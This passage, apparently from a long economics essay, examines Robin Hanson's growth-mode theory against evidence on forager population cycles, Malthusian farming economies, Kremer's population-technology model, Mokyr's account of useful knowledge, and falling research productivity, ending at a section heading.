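At 1% a year, a hundred foragers would have billions of descendants in less than 2,000 years. Anthropologists call the gap between such rates and the tiny long-run average the forager population paradox. Modern medicine and the end of local warfare might have raised the recent rates, but tax records of Sámi hunters in northern Norway and Finland, which begin in the 1550s, also show growth of 1% to 3% a year in good periods.

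In the same records, good periods ended for some Sámi communities when soldiers devastated them between 1577 and 1590. The population later grew quickly, then collapsed between 1645 and 1655 amid complaints of hunger and scarce game, probably because the hunters had outgrown their food supply. Tallavaara and Jørgensen used a simulation in which people deplete their food, and it produced similar cycles lasting 50 to 100 years. When they generated artificial radiocarbon dates from a population with such cycles, the cycles vanished and only the long-term average remained. Low growth rates estimated from radiocarbon dates are therefore compatible with rapid growth and frequent crashes.

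Population crashes can cancel fast growth almost completely. A population that grows by 1% a year for 70 years doubles, and losing half its members returns it to its original size. To match Hanson's average, it would have to end each cycle only 0.02% larger than it began. Unconnected disasters would be unlikely to keep growth and losses so closely balanced for two million years. Hunger could, because it worsens as a population outgrows its food and eases when numbers fall. The long-run average would then be a measure of how fast the limit on food rose, and we could infer very little from it about how fast people could multiply.

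Tallavaara and Jørgensen conclude that forager populations could not keep growing unless their environment became more productive. This gives culture a smaller role than Hanson does, and probably too small a role. Better clothing, boats and weapons let people live in places and eat foods that their ancestors could not. In territory already settled, better techniques were less certain to increase the population, since better weapons can also exhaust the game sooner. Many estimates of early world population multiply the inhabited area by the density of recent foragers. These estimates rise when people occupy new land, but they cannot show whether better techniques fed more people on the old land.

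Hanson recognised part of this problem in *Growth Mode Jump Example*, on Overcoming Bias. He welcomed Powell and colleagues' model as an example of how a new mode could begin once population reached a certain density, but noted that the faster improvement in tools did not clearly speed up population growth until farming began. This is a serious difficulty for a theory in which the way people spread knowledge sets the growth rate, because the change in learning came tens of thousands of years before the change in growth that would meet the criteria for a new mode.

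A shortage of good ideas is also an unlikely explanation for the slow growth. In Henrich's model, a group above the threshold improves in every generation, and 230,000 years is about 9,000 generations. Either improvements soon stopped adding to the food supply, or groups kept losing what they had gained. Crashes make such losses more likely, because a band that loses half its people also loses teachers, and when a band dies out, its knowledge is lost unless neighbours have copied it. The African ornaments and bone tools that vanished for tens of thousands of years may be an example. Hanson's smooth average could then conceal thousands of local advances that did not last.

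## How farming societies accumulated knowledge while staying poor

Farmers also suffered famines and collapses, but over thousands of years their numbers rose much further than those of foragers had. In Kremer's figures, the world's population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC, when farming was beginning, to 545 million in 1600. Living standards rose very little over this period. Maddison estimates that income per person was only about a fifth higher in 1500 than in the year 1. Growth theorists explain this combination with a loop in which better techniques feed more people, who then find further improvements.

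### From better techniques to more people

Malthusian conditions could last for thousands of years only because population could easily grow faster than technology. If land's share of output is one-third, technology has to grow by only about 0.023% a year to support population growth of 0.07% a year, roughly the average for the farming era. After a century of such progress, the same land could feed 7% more people. The number of European settlers in the Americas grew by 2.5% a year, which is enough to add 7% in less than three years.

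Kremer assumed, following Malthus, that better technology led to more people rather than higher incomes. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this by comparing countries. It used the number of years since most people in a country had taken up farming as a stand-in for the country's level of technology. Countries that started earlier did have more advanced communications, crafts and transport by AD 1000. If Malthus was right, they should also have had more people per square kilometre, but no higher incomes.

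The results fit the theory. Among the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, a country that had been farming for 1% longer had 1.34% more people per square kilometre, but only 0.16% more income per person, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Land that was 1% more productive supported 0.58% more people and raised income per person by 0.04%. Some hidden advantage might have produced both early farming and dense settlement, so Ashraf and Galor also predicted when farming began from the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species in each region. Using these predicted dates increased the estimated effect on density in the 96 countries with such data.

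The evidence on income is much weaker than the evidence on density because it comes from few countries and uses Maddison's rough estimates. The margin of error allows an income effect of up to about 0.4%. Even that is less than a third of the effect on density, so most of the benefit of better techniques went into larger populations.

### From more people to better techniques

Kremer's 1993 model adds the other half of the loop. With land fixed, income per person is *A*·*p*^(*a*−1), where *A* is technology and *p* is population. Setting it equal to subsistence income *ȳ* and solving for population gives:

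*p* = (*A*/*ȳ*)^(1/(1−*a*))

Population is therefore proportional to *A*^(1/(1−*a*)), so it grows 1/(1−*a*) times as fast as technology. If land's share, 1−*a*, is one-third, population grows three times as fast as technology.

Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. If *g* is the research productivity of one person, technology grows at the rate *g*·*p*. Combining the two steps gives the growth rate of population:

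(d*p*/d*t*)/*p* = *g* · *p*/(1−*a*)

The growth rate is proportional to the population, which is the case *B* = 1 in Roodman's equation. Growth in this model can speed up without anyone becoming cleverer or better educated.

The economist Ester Boserup had offered another reason why larger populations might improve their techniques. She argued that people adopt new methods when the old ones can no longer feed them. Kremer objects that rising incomes should then have weakened the incentive to invent, whereas over most of history incomes and the pace of invention rose together. This objection is strongest for recent centuries and weak for the farming era, when incomes barely rose. Scarcity may well have pushed some farmers then to dig canals or shorten fallow periods.

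### Regions that rising seas cut off

Because countries can borrow one another's inventions, a fair test of the model needs regions that had no contact. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, created such regions by flooding the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If the four regions began with similar technology and equally dense populations, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest by the time Columbus sailed.

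Kremer calculated the population density the model predicts for each region in 1500. He assumed that every region started with 0.031 people per square kilometre and set research productivity so that the prediction for the Old World matched its actual density.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
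| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, Australia had foragers with a varied toolkit, and Tasmania had the simplest tools. If size made no difference, the chance of technology following the exact order of land area would be 1 in 24. Adding tiny Flinders Island, whose last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them, reduces the chance to 1 in 120.

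The model predicts population densities less well. The Americas had more than six times as many people as it predicts, and Kremer's population figure for them is at the low end of published estimates. To match the Old World, he also had to assume research productivity more than six times as high as he had estimated from the history of world population. Assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region would raise the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2 people per square kilometre, still well below the actual figure.

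The ranking also has other possible explanations. A larger landmass tends to contain more species that people can domesticate, and Ashraf and Galor found that the supply of such species helps explain when farming began. The Old World may therefore have led because it started with better plants and animals, not because it had more inventors. Four or five regions are too few to separate these causes. The test is good evidence that small, isolated populations fall behind, but much weaker evidence that growth rises in direct proportion to population size.

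### Did growth speed up within the farming era?

World population rose 136-fold between 10,000 BC and 1600, so Kremer's simple model predicts that the growth rate also rose 136-fold. His milder version, in which each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, predicts a 26-fold rise. If farming was a growth mode, the growth rate should have stayed roughly constant once farmers made up most of the world's population.

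Kremer sees acceleration in the population figures, since growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.073% a year from then until 1600. But the first average combines very slow growth before 5000 BC with growth of about 0.07% a year afterwards. The average rate was almost the same from the year 1 to 1600, although the population throughout that period was at least 34 times as large as in 5000 BC.

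The table compares Kremer's population figures with two curves drawn through his values for 5000 BC and 1600. One grows at a constant rate and the other follows the simple model. All figures are in millions.

| Year | Kremer's figures | Constant growth rate | Growth rate proportional to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 3000 BC | 14 | 21 | 7 |
| 2000 BC | 27 | 42 | 9 |
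| 1000 BC | 50 | 86 | 13 |
| 1 | 170 | 175 | 20 |
| 1000 | 265 | 356 | 50 |
| 1600 | 545 | 545 | 545 |

The constant rate, with population doubling every 975 years, stays within a factor of two of Kremer's figures throughout. The simple model gives 20 million people in the year 1, less than an eighth of Kremer's figure. To reach 545 million in 1600 from so low a base, the modelled population has to grow very rapidly at the end, by up to 1.6% a year. The milder version is only a little closer, with 35 million in the year 1. Over these 6,600 years, a growth mode clearly fits the figures better than the simple model does.

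The constant rate is an average over long periods of faster and slower growth. Between 1000 and 200 BC population doubled about every 500 years, but from 200 to 600 AD it hardly grew. From 1400 to 1800 it grew by 0.24% a year, more than three times the average for the era. Part of this growth was recovery from the Black Death. The rest could be the beginning of the industrial mode or the acceleration that Kremer's model predicts.

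The starting date also matters, because a constant growth rate from 10,000 BC would give 33 million people by 5000 BC, over six times Kremer's figure. Hanson's account can explain the slow start, since farmers were a minority until then, but continuous acceleration explains it just as easily.

The early figures, which Garfinkel found largely speculative, may also be biased. Kremer notes that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled them, may have filled some gaps by assuming steady exponential growth, which would make the growth rate look more constant than it was.

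If the rate was constant, something must have offset the advantage of having more inventors. In Kremer's more general equation, when each invention adds a fixed amount to technology and land's share is one-third, growth stays constant only if eight times as many people produce just twice as many useful inventions a year. The reason may be that peasants in thousands of villages with little contact would often have made the same discovery, and most would never have heard of discoveries made elsewhere. On this view, the growth rate depended on how well techniques spread, and Hanson looks to the same factor to explain the difference between foraging and farming.

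### Seeds, settlement and trade

Foragers kept their knowledge mainly in their memories and tools. Farmers also stored some of it in their crops and herds. A farmer who sows grain from the best plants passes the improvement on in the seed, and a neighbour who obtains that seed benefits from generations of selection without repeating them. The neighbour must still learn when to sow and how to store the harvest, but copying through seed avoids much of the loss that Henrich's model predicts when learners imitate a skilled toolmaker.

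Farming societies improved their crops considerably. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, reports that 46% of the harvest from wild einkorn, an early wheat, is edible, compared with 76% for the modern domesticated kind. The grain harvested per unit of seed has risen at least fourfold in the past seven centuries, though some of that rise occurred in the industrial era. According to Ashraf and Galor, farming began where the most useful wild species lived, but some other regions proved more fertile once people brought domesticated plants and animals there.

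It is well established that crops and herds embody improvements. In *The Growth Groove Game*, Hanson suggests, explicitly as a guess, that this made the whole economy grow faster. He is less sure about settlement, which let farmers invest in heavy equipment, specialise and share ideas with more neighbours, because some foragers had settled long before.

In *Trade Made Farms*, Hanson hypothesizes that trade played a larger role, drawing on a proposal by the urban theorist Jane Jacobs. In her account, trading regions formed around local hubs and then merged into networks that spanned continents, so innovations, including farming techniques, spread much faster than they could among scattered nomads. This would make farming partly a result of better diffusion and explain why the earliest crops did not raise world growth at once.

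Ashraf and Galor's results give some indirect support to the idea that technology spread between farming societies. In 1500, other things being equal, a country lying entirely within 100 kilometres of a coast or river would have been about two and a half times as densely populated as one lying entirely further away. They attribute this to towns, trade and the spread of technology, though rivers and coasts also provide fish and water for crops. The advantage of an early start in farming also shrank over time. In their estimates based on domesticable wild species, a 1% longer history of farming went with 3.5% higher population density in the year 1 and 2.1% higher in 1500. They infer diminishing returns to a head start, but latecomers copying the pioneers would produce the same pattern.

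Writing let people store knowledge outside their heads, but Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, includes it among the inventions that did not change the growth rate when they appeared. Kremer's figures are consistent with this. Population grew 0.069% a year in the millennium before 3000 BC, around when writing began in Mesopotamia, and 0.066% a year in the millennium after. Few people could read, and early scribes mostly kept accounts, so writing probably did little at first to spread better ways of farming.

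### Early farmers got less food for their work

Bowles's comparison of recent foragers with recent farmers who used only hand tools suggests that the first farmers got less food for their effort than foragers did. He counted the hours spent growing, gathering and processing food, and allowed for seed and storage losses. Farmers obtained about 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work and foragers about 1,662. After he adjusted for the risk of depending on a few crops and the long wait between sowing and eating, farmers got slightly less than 60% as much as foragers.

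The comparison covers few populations, none of which lived 10,000 years ago, but most of the likely errors bias the comparison in favour of farmers. Recent farmers have metal blades and crops improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers mostly live on poor land because farmers took the rest. The real gap may therefore have been larger when farming began.

Even if farming was worse than foraging on average, people could still have had good reason to plant a little, because a few hours in a garden might replace the least rewarding hours of foraging. It is harder to explain why some groups went on to depend on crops. Like Scott, Bowles thinks settled life made it easier to raise children. He adds that farmers, who had stores and livestock to defend, may have invested more in weapons and used their greater numbers to push foragers aside. *Human transition from foraging to farming was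 a gradual co-evolution* (Santa Fe Institute, 2013) describes a model by Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi in which farming and private property developed together, since someone who plants a field needs to know that others will not take the harvest.

These findings are compatible with farming being a growth mode, which requires faster improvement but not a high starting level. Farming could have begun as a poor way to get food and still improved faster than foraging did. But if Bowles is right, farming first spread through births, property and force, and any advantage in accumulating knowledge came later. The delay was perhaps long, since domesticating rice in China may have taken up to 5,000 years.

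### Booms, collapses and replacement

Farming brought rapid population growth to Europe, but the growth did not last. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) combined 8,023 radiocarbon dates from 24 regions with skeletons from 101 cemeteries, and aligned the regions by the date farming reached each one. After farming arrived, population grew by 0.172% a year for about 420 years, which roughly doubled it. Over the next 840 years or so, it fell by a fifth on average, and by more in some regions, including Britain.

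The cemeteries support the first half of this pattern. Among the dead aged five and over, the share aged 5 to 19 rose from about 16% before farming to 27% afterwards, as expected in a population with more births. The evidence for the decline comes mainly from radiocarbon dates. EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* notes that this method has critics and that even its users admit many possible sources of error. Downey and colleagues reduced one of these by counting each phase of a site only once.

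Growth averages about 0.04% a year over the full 1,260-year cycle, so we can infer little from the boom about how fast farmers were improving their techniques. They were filling land that could support more farmers than foragers, and the later decline shows that they could not sustain even the population they had reached.

In *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025) modelled how farmers replaced foragers in three regions. In the model, each group grows until it reaches the limit of its food supply, contact with the other group raises its losses, and some foragers become farmers. The researchers searched for the growth rates and losses that best reproduced the radiocarbon record. The table gives average times, measured from the start of contact in the model.

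| Region | Farmers outnumber foragers | Foragers disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 years | 341 years |
| Kyushu, Japan | 417 years | 523 years |
| Denmark | 458 years | 735 years |

In more than half of the Danish simulations, some foragers remained at the end of the period. The estimates are rough, because they use only 58 to 102 dates per region and the researchers considered only cases in which farmers survive in the long run. But the model separates influences that a world population total combines. The number of farmers could rise through births, immigration or foragers taking up farming, and only births add to the world's population. In Kyushu, farmers seem to have begun replacing foragers mainly because foragers were declining, not because farmers were multiplying quickly.

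Local farming populations could also grow much faster than the world average. The researchers assumed that farmers with plenty of land could increase by 1.5% to 3.5% a year without any immigration, doubling every 20 to 46 years. A population growing at those rates can take over a region within a few centuries without any improvement in its crops. The slow average growth of the farming era reflects how often farmers found more land or better ways to use it.

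### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, by Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, is the most direct challenge to Hanson's account. They used 7,900 radiocarbon dates to estimate that the population of early foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew 0.04% a year. Populations grew at about the same rate in Australia and in European societies that were farming or taking it up, and estimates of world population that don't use radiocarbon dates gave a similar figure. They conclude that farming did not raise long-run population growth, and suggest that global climate or human biology regulated it everywhere.

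Other evidence fits this conclusion. Archaeology Magazine's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) describes an analysis indicating that the population of eastern North America nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago. People there domesticated plants only about 5,000 years ago, so farming cannot have started the growth.

If these rates are right, Hanson's 250-fold difference between farming and foraging does not apply to farmers and foragers who lived at the same time, because his farming rate is only about twice the foraging rate in Wyoming and Colorado. His foraging average may be so low because it covers the hundreds of thousands of years before the climate warmed, including crashes that cancelled earlier gains.

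However, the rates may not match as closely as they seem to. The estimate for North America as a whole is 0.05% a year, plus or minus 0.03 percentage points, a range wide enough to include Hanson's farming rate. An average over 10,000 years can also hide changes in the growth rate. Kremer's average of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 is close to the supposed universal rate, but in his figures growth was about 15 times as fast in the second half of that period as in the first.

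Zahid and colleagues also show that, with death rates like those of recent foragers, a population would grow by 0.04% a year if women had 4.11 children on average, and twice as fast if they had 4.15. A lasting rise in births after people took up farming would therefore have made populations grow explosively unless deaths rose almost as much. Hunger could have kept births and deaths nearly equal, as it may have done among earlier foragers, though the researchers doubt that local conditions could produce such similar growth rates in such different places.

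Foragers could not have kept growing at that rate forever. Growth of 0.04% a year for 10,000 years makes a population 55 times as large, and no known improvement in hunting or gathering would let the same land feed that many people. The people of Wyoming and Colorado had room to grow because their ancestors had recently entered an almost empty continent and the climate was warming. Farming populations also got much of their early growth from new land, but once they had filled it, they could keep growing by breeding better crops and getting more from each field. Radiocarbon dates don't show whether growth came from new land or better techniques. Old grains and animal bones can help, because they show how much people had changed the plants and animals they lived on.

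## Organised research and expert networks in the industrial era

Farmers usually improved their crops while growing food. In the industrial era, more and more people have earned their living by finding things out, and they share their results with strangers in the same field. This practice took about four centuries to develop. Scholars wrote to one another, then founded societies and journals. Engineers made invention a profession in the late eighteenth century, and universities and companies set up research laboratories in the nineteenth.

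### Letters and open science

From the sixteenth century, scholars across Europe exchanged letters and printed books in a network they called the Republic of Letters. The economic historian Joel Mokyr considers this network central to the origins of modern growth. In *Culture, Growth, and Economic Thought*, Mokyr (2017) argues that its members published their discoveries because keeping them secret did nothing for a scholar's reputation. Scholars could reach readers in all of Europe's many competing states.

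The network was sometimes slow to settle a question. Girolamo Fracastoro proposed in 1546 that small organisms cause infectious disease, and in 1687 Giovanni Bonomo blamed some skin diseases on tiny creatures he had seen through a microscope. Most doctors accepted the germ theory only in the last third of the nineteenth century. Mokyr calls knowledge "tight" when people hold it confidently and few disagree. Looser knowledge may have little effect on what people do. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis found that fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he could not explain why, and many colleagues ignored him.

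Printing and journals also reduced what Mokyr calls access costs, the time and money it takes to learn something another person already knows. These costs matter more as knowledge grows, because each person can master a smaller share of it.

### Why earlier inventions ran dry

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge about how nature behaves, such as the fact that air has weight, and prescriptive knowledge, which consists of instructions for doing something, such as building a pump. *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* (Mokyr 2016) defines the "epistemic base" of a technique as whatever people know about why it works. Farmers spread manure for thousands of years with almost no epistemic base. The manure worked, but nobody could use chemistry to figure out what else might feed a plant.

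Inventors who know little about why a technique works have to rely on trial and error, which is slow and expensive. Some also waste years on impossible projects, such as perpetual motion machines. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) shows that income per person in England and Sweden barely grew between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries, despite important inventions such as the printing press. According to Mokyr, these inventions did not lead to continuing improvements.

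The steam engine is Mokyr's main example of how the two kinds of knowledge came to support each other. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, and Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump. Denis Papin could then design an engine in the 1690s that used air pressure to push a piston into a vacuum. Thomas Newcomen installed a working engine in 1712. Attempts to understand such engines later produced thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, which helped engineers design better ones. Mokyr (2025), in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, describes a similar loop in medicine, where Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope lens of 1830 let biologists see bacteria clearly.

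Mokyr's examples show convincingly that science and technology can advance each other, but he chose them from the successes, so they don't show how much growth this feedback caused. They are also better at explaining why growth continued than why it began, since a competent carpenter could build a spinning jenny, one of the first important textile machines, without any new science.

### Growth from trade and growth from knowledge

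Mokyr contrasts Smithian growth, which comes from trade and specialisation, with growth from knowledge, which he calls Schumpeterian after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026), he adds two other sources of growth, capital accumulation and better institutions. He argues that all of these except knowledge run into diminishing returns.

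The gains from cheaper transport are limited. Suppose transport accounts for a fifth of the value of all goods. Halving its cost saves a tenth of their value, and halving it again saves another twentieth, but further cuts can never bring the total saving above a fifth. War or bad government can also undo the gains. Wider markets can therefore make a society richer without starting a growth mode, which requires a lasting increase in the growth rate. If Hanson's unexplained 58-year term reflects the expansion of trade before factories, that growth would have faded unless knowledge had also begun to grow faster.

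Growth from trade and growth from knowledge are hard to separate in practice. Traders carry ideas as well as goods, and an invention earns more in a large market. Mokyr thinks these interactions make it impossible to divide growth neatly between the two. He is more certain that growth from trade must eventually end than that growth from knowledge can continue forever.

### Counting journals

If industry was a new growth mode, some process within the old economy should already have been growing at close to the new rate. Hanson looked for such a process in the counts of scientific activity that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price published in 1963. The table also shows how much each quantity would grow in a century at the given rate.

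| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in a century |
|---|---|---|
| World product, around 1750 | about 100 years | 2-fold |
| Journals and scientific societies, 1650–1750 | 30 years | 10-fold |
| Journals, from about 1750 | 15 years | 100-fold |
| "Important" discoveries | 20 years | 32-fold |
| US engineers | 10 years | 1,000-fold |

In 1750 the number of journals was growing several times as fast as the world economy, at about the rate the economy reached in the twentieth century. Hanson suggests that farming societies had spread knowledge mainly from place to place, as seeds and objects, while in the industrial era "articulate specialists" in each subject exchanged it over long distances. He says the figures support this only weakly.

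The match is less surprising than it looks. There were very few journals in 1750 and a great many two centuries later. Anything that grows 10,000-fold in two centuries doubles every 15 years on average, whether or not it affects the economy. Hanson also had several series to choose from, and he accepted any doubling time between 6 and 15 years as a possible match because his two fits gave different rates for industry.

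The number of journals is also a poor measure of useful knowledge. Price counted every journal ever founded, including those that had closed. When a field splits into two specialties, each may start a journal although nobody has learned anything new. The list of important discoveries grew more slowly than the number of journals. This suggests that the average journal contributed less as the number rose, though which discoveries are important is a matter of judgement.

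The largest omission from journal counts is what craftsmen knew. Much of their skill was tacit, meaning they could not fully write it down, and apprentices learned it by working beside a master. The counts are better evidence of how experts communicated. They show that a fast-growing network for exchanging written results existed by 1750, but not that British industry depended on it.

### When English productivity began to rise

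*When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) gives the best estimates of when English productivity began to grow, inferring it from wages and population. If techniques stay the same, wages fall when more people work the same land and rise when fewer do. Between 1300 and 1450, the Black Death and other plagues halved England's population, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels. That would not have happened if techniques had improved much in between. After 1630, wages were higher than the old pattern implied for the size of the population.

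| Period | Productivity growth per decade | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0% | none |
| 1600–1800 | 2% | 350 years |
| 1810–1860 | 5% | 140 years |
| 1800–1870, if land had stayed as important | 16% | 43 years |

The last two rows differ because steam engines burned coal, whereas earlier sources of energy such as firewood and fodder had needed land. By these estimates, 10% more land would have raised output by about 5.4% before industry and 2.9% by 1860. Population growth therefore reduced wages less than before, and in the model, less productivity growth is enough to explain why wages rose. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that a simpler model would count the whole change as productivity. On their preferred estimate, much of the industrial acceleration came from the removal of land as a limit on growth, and less of it from a faster flow of improvements. Removing that limit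 still depended on knowing how to build steam engines.

Productivity started to grow around 1600, about sixty years before the Royal Society and the first scientific journals, which is awkward for any account that begins with organised science. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including printing, rising literacy, overseas trade and the decline of feudalism. Printing would fit Mokyr's emphasis on access costs, but the productivity estimates can't show which causes mattered.

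They also find that population responded to income much more slowly than simple Malthusian theory suggests. After a plague, population would have taken between 116 and 354 years to recover half its loss, depending on assumptions about days worked, so income could stay above its old level for centuries. Population is therefore a poor guide to output over a few hundred years, though the slow response matters less over several thousand.

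### Mechanics and engineers

Early industry owed more to craftsmen than to scientists. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) reports that insurers of textile mills listed the machinery as "clockmaker's work", because it needed the same precisely cut gears as a clock. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken many of London's best clockmakers and instrument makers.

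Kelly and colleagues compared the 41 counties of England to explain where the textile industry grew. They estimated each county's supply of mechanical skill in the 1790s from the occupations of men aged 60 and over in the 1851 census, most of whom had been apprentices in the 1790s. Mechanical skill, wages in the 1760s and access to markets explained 70% of the differences between counties in the share of men working in textiles by the 1830s. A county with 1% more mechanics and toolmakers had a textile share about 2% higher, and one with 1% higher wages had a share about 6% lower. Literacy, local banks and nearby coal did not help explain the differences.

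Mechanics might have moved to places where textile mills were already growing. To allow for this, Kelly and colleagues predicted skill from what it cost to become an apprentice watchmaker in the mid-eighteenth century, before most of the mills existed, and the results barely changed. Skill did not predict the location of trades whose techniques were not changing, such as shoemaking, which makes it less likely that skilled counties were better at everything. The study explains where in England the textile industry grew, but because it compares only English counties, it cannot show why England industrialised before other countries.

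*The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (Meisenzahl and Mokyr, 2011) studied 759 mechanics and engineers and argued that their small improvements made the great inventions productive. Mokyr does not regard craftsmen as an alternative to science. In the terms of his theory, Britain had an unusually large number of people who could carry out instructions and correct them. But the more of early industry is due to these people, the less of it before about 1850 can be due to scientific understanding.

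Engineers connected scientists with working mechanics. At the first meeting of what became the Institution of Civil Engineers, in 1818, Henry Robinson Palmer described the engineer as a "mediator between the Philosopher and the working Mechanic", where "philosopher" meant a scientist. Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, used British patents to measure the profession's growth.

| Period | Share of patents by engineers |
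|---|---|
| Before 1760 | almost none |
| 1800–1810 | about 10% |
| 1840s | 20% |
| 1860s | just under 30% |

Engineers produced more patents per decade than any other kind of inventor. Their patents were of higher quality on several measures, covered more kinds of technology and more often had a co-inventor. People who began to call themselves engineers partway through their careers became more productive afterwards, but this does not prove that becoming an engineer made them better inventors, since success might have led them to adopt the title. French patents from 1791 to 1843 show no similar rise in the number of engineers, and many of the engineers who patented in France were British.

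Hanlon applies Adam Smith's point about specialisation to invention. Someone who designs machines all year gets better at it than a manufacturer who does so occasionally. Specialised design was a new way of creating knowledge, and it appeared at about the right time, a century before the company laboratory. It is therefore a better candidate than the laboratory for what started the industrial mode. However, people other than these specialists still took out more than 70% of patents in the 1860s, and productivity was growing by only about half a per cent a year.

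Growth reached its modern pace after organisations began to do research routinely. From the 1820s Justus von Liebig trained chemists in a university laboratory at Giessen, and later in the century German dye companies hired chemists to search for new products. American firms followed, and according to *Inventing modern invention* (2024), laboratories such as AT&T's Bell Labs and DuPont's Experimental Station employed hundreds of researchers with doctorates. The paper cites a suggestion by Ashish Arora and colleagues that the rise of such laboratories helped speed up American productivity growth between 1920 and 1970, and their decline helped slow it afterwards. Electric power, better roads and mass schooling arrived in the same decades, so timing alone cannot show how much the laboratories contributed.

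### The research equation

Professional research makes it possible to compare the growth of knowledge with the effort that goes into it. The economist Charles Jones relates the two in an equation:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *θ* · *S*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of *A*, the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by productivity. *S* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and *θ* is a constant. If *λ* is less than 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, for instance because some of them make the same discovery. *β* measures how much harder it becomes to raise *A* by another 1% as *A* grows.

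If *β* is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep ideas growing at a constant rate forever. Early models of growth through research worked this way, including the 1992 model that won Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt the other half of Mokyr's prize. These models imply that ten times as many researchers would produce much faster growth. Jones objected that the number of researchers in rich countries had risen many times over while growth had not sped up.

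If *β* is positive, growth is constant only when *S*^*λ* rises exactly as fast as *A*^*β*. Research effort growing at a rate *n* then gives:

growth rate of *A* = *λn*/*β*

If *λ* is 1, *β* is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, ideas grow by 1.33% a year. If the number of researchers then stops growing, ideas continue to accumulate, but their growth rate halves within 25 years and each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before.

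| Doubling of *A* | Researchers grow 4% a year | Number of researchers stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 52 years | 175 years |
| Second | 52 years | 1,400 years |
| Third | 52 years | 11,200 years |

The same equation can describe farming. In Kremer's Malthusian example, population rises with the cube of technology, and the number of inventors rises with it. If *β* is three times *λ*, the extra inventors offset the growing difficulty of invention, and technology grows at a constant rate. The equation does not explain why the two effects should balance so exactly.

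Industry broke the automatic link between better technology and more inventors, because richer people no longer had more children. The number of researchers still rose because the population kept growing for other reasons and societies trained and paid a larger share of people to do research.

### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much harder research has become. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, then divided the growth rate of productivity by that number. In the United States, the effective number had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth had slowed somewhat. Productivity growth per researcher had therefore fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. If *λ* is 1, their figures imply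 that *β* is about 3 for the whole economy, the value in the example above.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that research on computer chips, crops and medicine had become less productive. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950.

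Mokyr replies to such findings that inventors may have picked the low-hanging fruit, but science gives them taller ladders and the tree is still growing. Lasers, fast computers and gene editing have made possible research that was impossible before. This is a good reason not to judge the future of invention from one ageing technology, such as the computer chip. It is a weaker reply to the figures for the whole economy, because American researchers had lasers and computers for much of the period in which their measured productivity fell. For productivity to stop falling, new tools would have to arrive faster, or help more, than they did in the twentieth century.

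There are two better reasons to doubt the size of the fall in research productivity. First, official statistics count people in formal research and missed the many inventors who worked in small workshops in the 1930s, so the true number of researchers probably rose less than 23-fold. Second, Bloom and colleagues measure output as percentage growth, which exaggerates the decline if each idea adds a fixed amount to productivity, as Philippon's results suggest. American productivity roughly tripled over the period, so measuring in fixed amounts would reduce the fall from 41-fold to a little over tenfold. Neither objection seems big enough to eliminate the fall.

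Growth in the industrial era may therefore have stayed roughly constant because the number of people looking for ideas rose as ideas became harder to find. If world population stops growing, the number of researchers can keep rising only while their share of the population rises, which cannot continue indefinitely.

That limit is still some way off. UNESCO counted nearly 9 million full-time researchers in 2018, or about one person in 900. If their number grew by 4% a year while population stayed the same, researchers would make up a tenth of humanity after about 110 years and all of it after about 170. Growth would probably slow long before then, because other work also needs people and not everyone would be equally good at research. Unless machines take over research or people make it much more productive, the industrial mode cannot keep its growth rate indefinitely.

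## How a small fast-growing sector can take over an economy

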